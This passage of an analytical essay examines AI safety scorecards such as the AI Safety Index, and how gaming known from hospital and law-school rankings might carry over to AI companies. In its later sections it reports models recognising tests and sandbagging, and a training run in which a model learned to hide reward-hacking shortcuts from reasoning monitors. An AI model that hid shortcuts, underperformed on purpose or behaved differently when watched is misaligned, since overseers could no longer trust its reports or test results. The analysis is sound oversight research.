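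| Google DeepMind | "Would" put release or development on hold (version 1) | "May" do so (version 2), then no commitment (versions 3.0 and 3.1) | C+ to C |
| Meta | Stop at its highest risk level | Continue development with measures to reduce the risk (April 2026) | D+ to C− |

Anthropic and Meta weakened their pledges between the last two editions, and both got higher grades for their safety frameworks. OpenAI had changed its policy earlier, in April 2025. Three months later the institute credited it with a more robust approach to managing risk, and in December its framework grade rose from C to C+. Only Google DeepMind's grade fell in July 2026, and the company's pledge was already gone in version 3.0, before the April 2026 update to version 3.1.

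The reviewers noticed the retreat, and one wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." But the companies had also added to their frameworks. Anthropic had promised regular risk reports and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Meta had added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers, and Google DeepMind had extended its framework to more of the AI use inside the company. The reviewers had to combine all this into one letter grade, and for Anthropic and Meta the additions seem to have counted for more than the retreat.

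The grading instructions help explain why. An A requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, measures to reduce risk, and strong accountability and documentation. A C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or governance details. The scale doesn't cover whether a company binds itself to stop, so a framework that becomes more complete but less binding can still qualify for a higher grade. The retreat may have kept Anthropic from rising above a B−, but readers can't tell from the grade whether it did.

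The companies' defense has some merit. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that strong measures by one company regardless of its rivals could backfire. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the danger may increase. The reviewers replied that when every company makes its safeguards depend on its rivals' behavior, they all have an excuse to lower their standards together.

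Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody can know in advance whether a company will keep an expensive promise. But the old pledges were definite enough for outsiders to hold a company to them. The institute could grade the strength of a company's commitments separately from the completeness of its framework and let readers decide which matters more.

Law is also a likely reason the frameworks have become more detailed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish frameworks that cover thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and the European Union's code of practice has similar requirements. The institute itself links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines. A company may therefore have earned a better documentation grade by preparing for regulators rather than by responding to the Index.

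### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates and ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings as its indicators for safety frameworks. SaferAI also shared its evidence with the institute, but the institute's reviewers decide the grades themselves.

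On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman evaluates what leading developers do to prevent catastrophic risks. The institute uses the site's list of companies' safety research in the existential safety domain. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so the institute adds newer research. It also adds work by companies the site doesn't cover.

Sharing evidence saves effort and spares companies from answering the same questions repeatedly. But high ratings from both SaferAI and the institute are weaker confirmation than high ratings from two independent investigations would be, because a mistake in the shared evidence, or anything the four headings leave out, could affect both.

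### Whether companies respond

The clearest response is that more companies answer the survey. Apparently three of seven answered for the July 2025 edition, then five of eight in December and five of nine in July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in December 2025. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described Meta as the only American company still refusing, and the institute publicly advised it to take part. Meta answered the next survey, but xAI stopped answering.

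In its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute called these answers a win for transparency. Readers did learn things from them that companies had not disclosed before, but a company can fill in a questionnaire without making its AI any safer.

Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+ when it started answering the survey, and xAI's fell from C to D when it stopped. Survey participation can explain only part of these changes, since Google DeepMind answered both times and its information-sharing grade still rose from C to B−. The drop in xAI's information-sharing grade also accounts for only about a third of its overall decline.

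Whistleblower policies are a better sign that companies may be changing what they do. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later, Anthropic had published one, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in the survey. A policy that protects employees who report dangers is worth having even if nobody grades it. But California's new law also protects such employees and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report, so Anthropic may have had reasons to act other than the institute's advice.

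Companies have been much slower to follow the harder advice. The institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2025 to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable, and had to repeat the advice to all three in July 2026. It told Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek in July 2025 to publish safety frameworks, and neither had done so a year later. It also asked every company for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the very advanced AI the company hoped to build, but in 2026 it still found no explicit strategy at any of them.

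Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He had earlier told Kulp that Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of improvement. He may well hear things from employees that outsiders don't, but he also has an obvious interest in believing that the Index works. He named no company in either interview that had said it changed a policy because of its grade.

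Mistral's first grade, in July 2026, makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare how quickly Mistral changed before and after that date with how quickly similar ungraded companies did. Data from one company would be weak evidence, but the comparison would help to separate the effect of the Index from the effect of new laws.

### Criticism of the Index

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as the one for protecting safeguards against retraining, which is much harder for an open model to satisfy. But it doesn't explain most of Mistral's failing grades, because a company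 with open models can still test them before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. The institute found that Mistral had no safety framework of its own, scored poorly on safety benchmarks and consistently played down the risks of advanced AI.

Axios also pointed out that the institute has long favored aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent reviewers share its concerns. Two of them, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, have warned publicly about losing control of AI. People who worry less about this might give higher grades for existential safety, or might count it for less than a sixth of the total.

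The institute replies in its methodology that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. Most people who know enough to grade these companies will have opinions about them, so this is a fair answer, though an incomplete one. If the institute published the range of grades in each domain, without names, readers could see how much the result depends on who is on the panel.

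The indicator for the October 2025 statement on superintelligence is harder to defend. It gives a company credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing AI far beyond human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Kulp reports that the Future of Life Institute itself recruited public figures to sign the statement. Two of the 37 indicators, this one and the survey, therefore measure cooperation with the publisher of the Index. They would make up only about 3 percent of the overall grade under equal weights, but a company could reasonably object to losing any credit for disagreeing with the organization that grades it.

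## Which forms of gaming carry over to AI scorecards

AI companies could use any of the four methods that hospitals and law schools have used to raise their grades without improving. The strongest evidence that they do comes from a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how much people like their answers. Nobody has yet shown that an AI company gamed a safety scorecard, so most warnings about such gaming are inferences from the older cases.

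| Route | AI counterpart | Shown so far | Inferred from hospitals and law schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case selection | Choosing which models or versions outsiders see and grade | Companies tested many versions privately and had to publish only one score | Companies would keep a risky model out of sight to protect a safety grade |
| Moving effort | Writing policies and training for known tests | Training on a leaderboard's data raises scores on similar tests much more than on other tasks | Scorecards draw effort away from safety work that nobody grades |
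| Redefinition | Changing or stretching a danger threshold | One company publicly reported being below a threshold that it privately thought it might have passed | Companies change thresholds to get better grades |
| False reporting | Claims about tests and safeguards that outsiders can't check | Companies' safety reports have contained errors | Some companies invent results |

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

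On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 243 models from 42 providers, using records of about two million of these contests. It found that the site let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

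Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and each got about as many votes as those two, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

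Choosing the best of several versions raises a score more when the versions really differ. Two versions of another model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that improvement is genuine, because the company can release the version people prefer. Companies would have reason to test versions privately even if nobody published the scores, but they would then have no reason to hide the lower ones.

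The simulations in the paper are less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, although testing more versions should never reduce the gain. The lead researchers also work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, but anyone with a model to submit could repeat its experiment with identical copies.

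A patient whom surgeons refuse may die. Withholding a version of a chatbot from the public does no comparable harm, though it hurts readers who trust the ranking and competitors who submitted only one version. In addition, Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety.

### Models that never leave the company

A more worrying form of selection for safety would involve models that a company uses internally but doesn't release. The AI Safety Index grades each company's risk assessment on its current flagship models, but the company may already be using more powerful ones. The public can draw the wrong conclusions if it sees only the released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation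 hard to believe, and raises the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times.

There is no evidence that any company has kept a model internal to protect its safety grade. A company may withhold a model because it is unfinished or too expensive to offer, and withholding a dangerous one may benefit the public. But an unreleased model can still cause harm, for example by acting against its developer's wishes while it has access to the company's computers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The other five companies in the Index did not take part.

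Researchers detected case selection in heart surgery by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation. The equivalent for AI would be a list of every powerful model a company runs. Anthropic has partly done this, since its August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But Anthropic chooses what the report covers, while hospitals can't choose which heart attack patients appear in Medicare's records.

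### Training for the test

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that some models might fit the style and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena too closely. To measure how much a developer could gain this way, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same total amount of training but different shares of data from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on similar test questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. This is the competition between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. When the amount of training is fixed, every example from the site displaces one that might have improved the model at something else.

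Companies might also raise safety scores simply by building more capable models, and then present the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this possibility across many safety tests. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
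2. They combined these into one capability score, using the pattern that accounted for the most variation between models (about 71 percent of it).
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100 percent and unrelated ones about zero.

Two tests that researchers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with capability, at 78.7 percent for a conversation test called MT-Bench and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena. The tests of general capability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so Ren and colleagues concluded that these alignment tests largely measured capability too.

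That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any single test, so almost anything related to ability will correlate more strongly with it than with any one test. The chatbots also ranged from tiny to large, and a wide range tends to produce high correlations. The leading companies' flagship models are probably closer in ability, so capability may explain less of the difference between their safety scores.

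A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents, although it could do more harm in the hands of a criminal. The score is misleading in the same way as a law school's bar results that aren't adjusted for its students' ability on arrival. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety tests report how closely the results correlate with capability, which would let a publisher correct for capability much as New York corrects for patients' illnesses.

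Tests make up only about 7 percent of the grade in the AI Safety Index if reviewers weight indicators equally, so companies have more to gain by improving their documents than their test results. The fuller safety frameworks and weaker pledges of 2026 fit that pattern, but new laws required much of the same paperwork. Nobody has measured whether writing it took people or money away from reducing risk. Paperwork probably competes less with risk reduction than scholarships do with teaching at a law school, because a company can hire more policy staff without moving its researchers. Writing down who has the authority to stop a release can also help when the decision comes.

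### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A bypass patient's heart, by contrast, works the same whether or not the state is counting deaths. A model might behave unusually well in a test of its conduct, or do worse than it can in a test of dangerous abilities. Either would make the model look safer than it is, even if everyone at the company was honest.

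Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest model, discusses evaluation awareness alongside deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It is not known how much evaluation awareness has improved any company's grade.

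Google has also described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts made them harder to see. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

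Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's full report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would have mentioned 89 and taken 11 silently. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and taking 46 silently. Someone who counted only the telltale words would have seen a great improvement, even though total shortcuts had grown by about a quarter and silent ones had roughly quadrupled.

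In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, although each result comes from a single run, and the run that penalized the reasoning was small and not part of any product.

The result is not evidence about how companies respond to grades, because training repeatedly pushes a model toward a higher score, while a company sees its Index grade about twice a year and can ignore it. But a publisher could create a similar problem by taking points off for every shortcut or accident a company discloses. The easiest way for a company to raise its grade would then be to disclose less, or to train models not to mention their shortcuts.

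### Just below a factor of two

Law schools improved their reported employment rates by stretching the definition of a job. AI companies could similarly redefine the thresholds in their safety frameworks, which determine when a model or situation is dangerous enough to need more precautions. Anthropic's August 2026 report has sections on two thresholds the company had recently updated, one for novel chemical and biological weapons and one for AI that automates AI research.

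*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the research threshold, which took effect in July. Anthropic meets it if the company sees, or expects to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible for the increase.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible.

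METR had access to the private version and published its conclusions in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used Anthropic's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

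Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the company's doubt about that estimate, and readers who cared about the threshold needed to know that the company might have passed it. Many law schools did much the same when they advertised an accurate employment rate without saying what kinds of jobs it included. Unlike the law schools, though, Anthropic gave the fuller version to an outsider who was free to disagree in public.

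Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to settle the matter. METR also investigated this at greater length in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the team thought progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast. The main calculation from test scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

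The answer can also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year in a slow period, 12 in a fast one and 21 now. They are improving 2.1 times as fast as in the slow period but only 1.75 times as fast as in the fast one. This matters for Anthropic because its progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first told investors in a filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

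None of this shows that a scorecard influenced Anthropic's wording. Even without being graded, a company may want to avoid crossing its own threshold, because crossing it can bring bad publicity and costly precautions. A revised threshold can also be an improvement. The Future of Life Institute had advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and METR could challenge the company's claim so precisely only because the threshold contained a number.

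AI companies have more freedom than law schools had, since they write their own definitions and decide when they have met them. That also makes their claims hard to compare. In October, Google reported no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research at the company, which could mean Google is behind Anthropic or is measuring something else.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Investigators caught the University of Illinois inventing test scores, but no investigation has caught an AI company inventing safety results. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody outside an AI company has a copy of its internal test results, whereas the organization that runs the LSAT had Illinois's true scores on file.

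Sometimes developers don't publish enough detail for the public to check their claims. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Google had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish that kind of information. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, which may well have been true, but readers had no results to examine.

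Errors in Anthropic's reports show how much depends on the company's own records. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how people used its models, that the models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

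Anthropic discovered a more serious problem itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had graded the company on its earlier account would have given it too much credit, even though nobody had lied.

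Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading its report, because the company disclosed mistakes it could have concealed. He admits that this opinion depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones. Giving credit for disclosure is still sensible, because a company that loses points for admitting an error has less reason to look for others.

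Outside reviewers had very different access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026:

- **September:** METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on scores from 212 tests, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.
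- **October:** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing.
- **November:** For its investigation of AI research, METR spent eleven weeks collecting internal data and interviewing staff. It neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version.

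A reviewer who works from a company's own data can spot a weak argument or a miscounted answer, as METR did, but could easily miss an invented number. New York's auditors can check hospitals' reports against patients' charts, and the state can compare the reports with death records. AI reviewers would need a similar check, such as repeating a sample of the company's tests on the same models.

Secrecy is also easier to defend in AI than in heart surgery. Anthropic said it removed material that could help other developers speed up their work, and if faster progress is dangerous, publishing the evidence might increase the risk. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and readers can't tell the difference, so they have to trust the reviewer.

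### Reasons for caution about the comparison

New York's early report cards covered 30 hospitals, and U.S. News ranks nearly 200 law schools. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, too few for most of the statistical methods that exposed gaming in the older cases. If eight companies each had an even chance of rising or falling, six or more would move in the same direction 29 percent of the time. Several of these companies also became subject to the same new laws at about the same time. However, reviewers can study each company closely when there are so few, whereas spending eleven weeks inside every law school would have been impractical.

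AI also lacks an outcome measure like the death rate of all heart attack patients, which Dranove and colleagues used to look for harm from New York's report cards. If an AI company gets a better grade while its models become more dangerous, researchers may have no comparable data to detect it until something goes badly wrong. They would find it equally hard to show that a better grade had made anyone safer.

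Expert judgment makes some kinds of gaming harder. A law school knew exactly how much a median LSAT score counted, while the weights in the Index depend on seven reviewers, who can mark a company down for a trick that no rule covers. Ederer and colleagues' theory suggests that this uncertainty should encourage companies to spread their effort more widely. But law school deans mailed glossy magazines to one another to impress human judges, and a long, well-written safety framework might likewise impress the Index's reviewers more than it should.

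There is also little sign so far that companies lose customers over a poor safety grade. This doesn't remove the incentive to game the grades, because surgeons in Pennsylvania cared more about how they compared with others than about losing business. But that motive may be weaker at AI companies, because the surgeons were named individually, while responsibility for a company's D is spread across thousands of employees.

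The incentive to game a safety scorecard may therefore still be weak. A high place on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, brings publicity that helps sell a product, and companies tested dozens of versions there. Frankel and Kartik's theory predicts that gaming increases with the stakes, so the lack of proven gaming on safety scorecards may mean only that the grades don't yet matter much. If governments or large customers began choosing AI suppliers by their safety grades, the law schools' experience would become a much better guide to how developers would respond.
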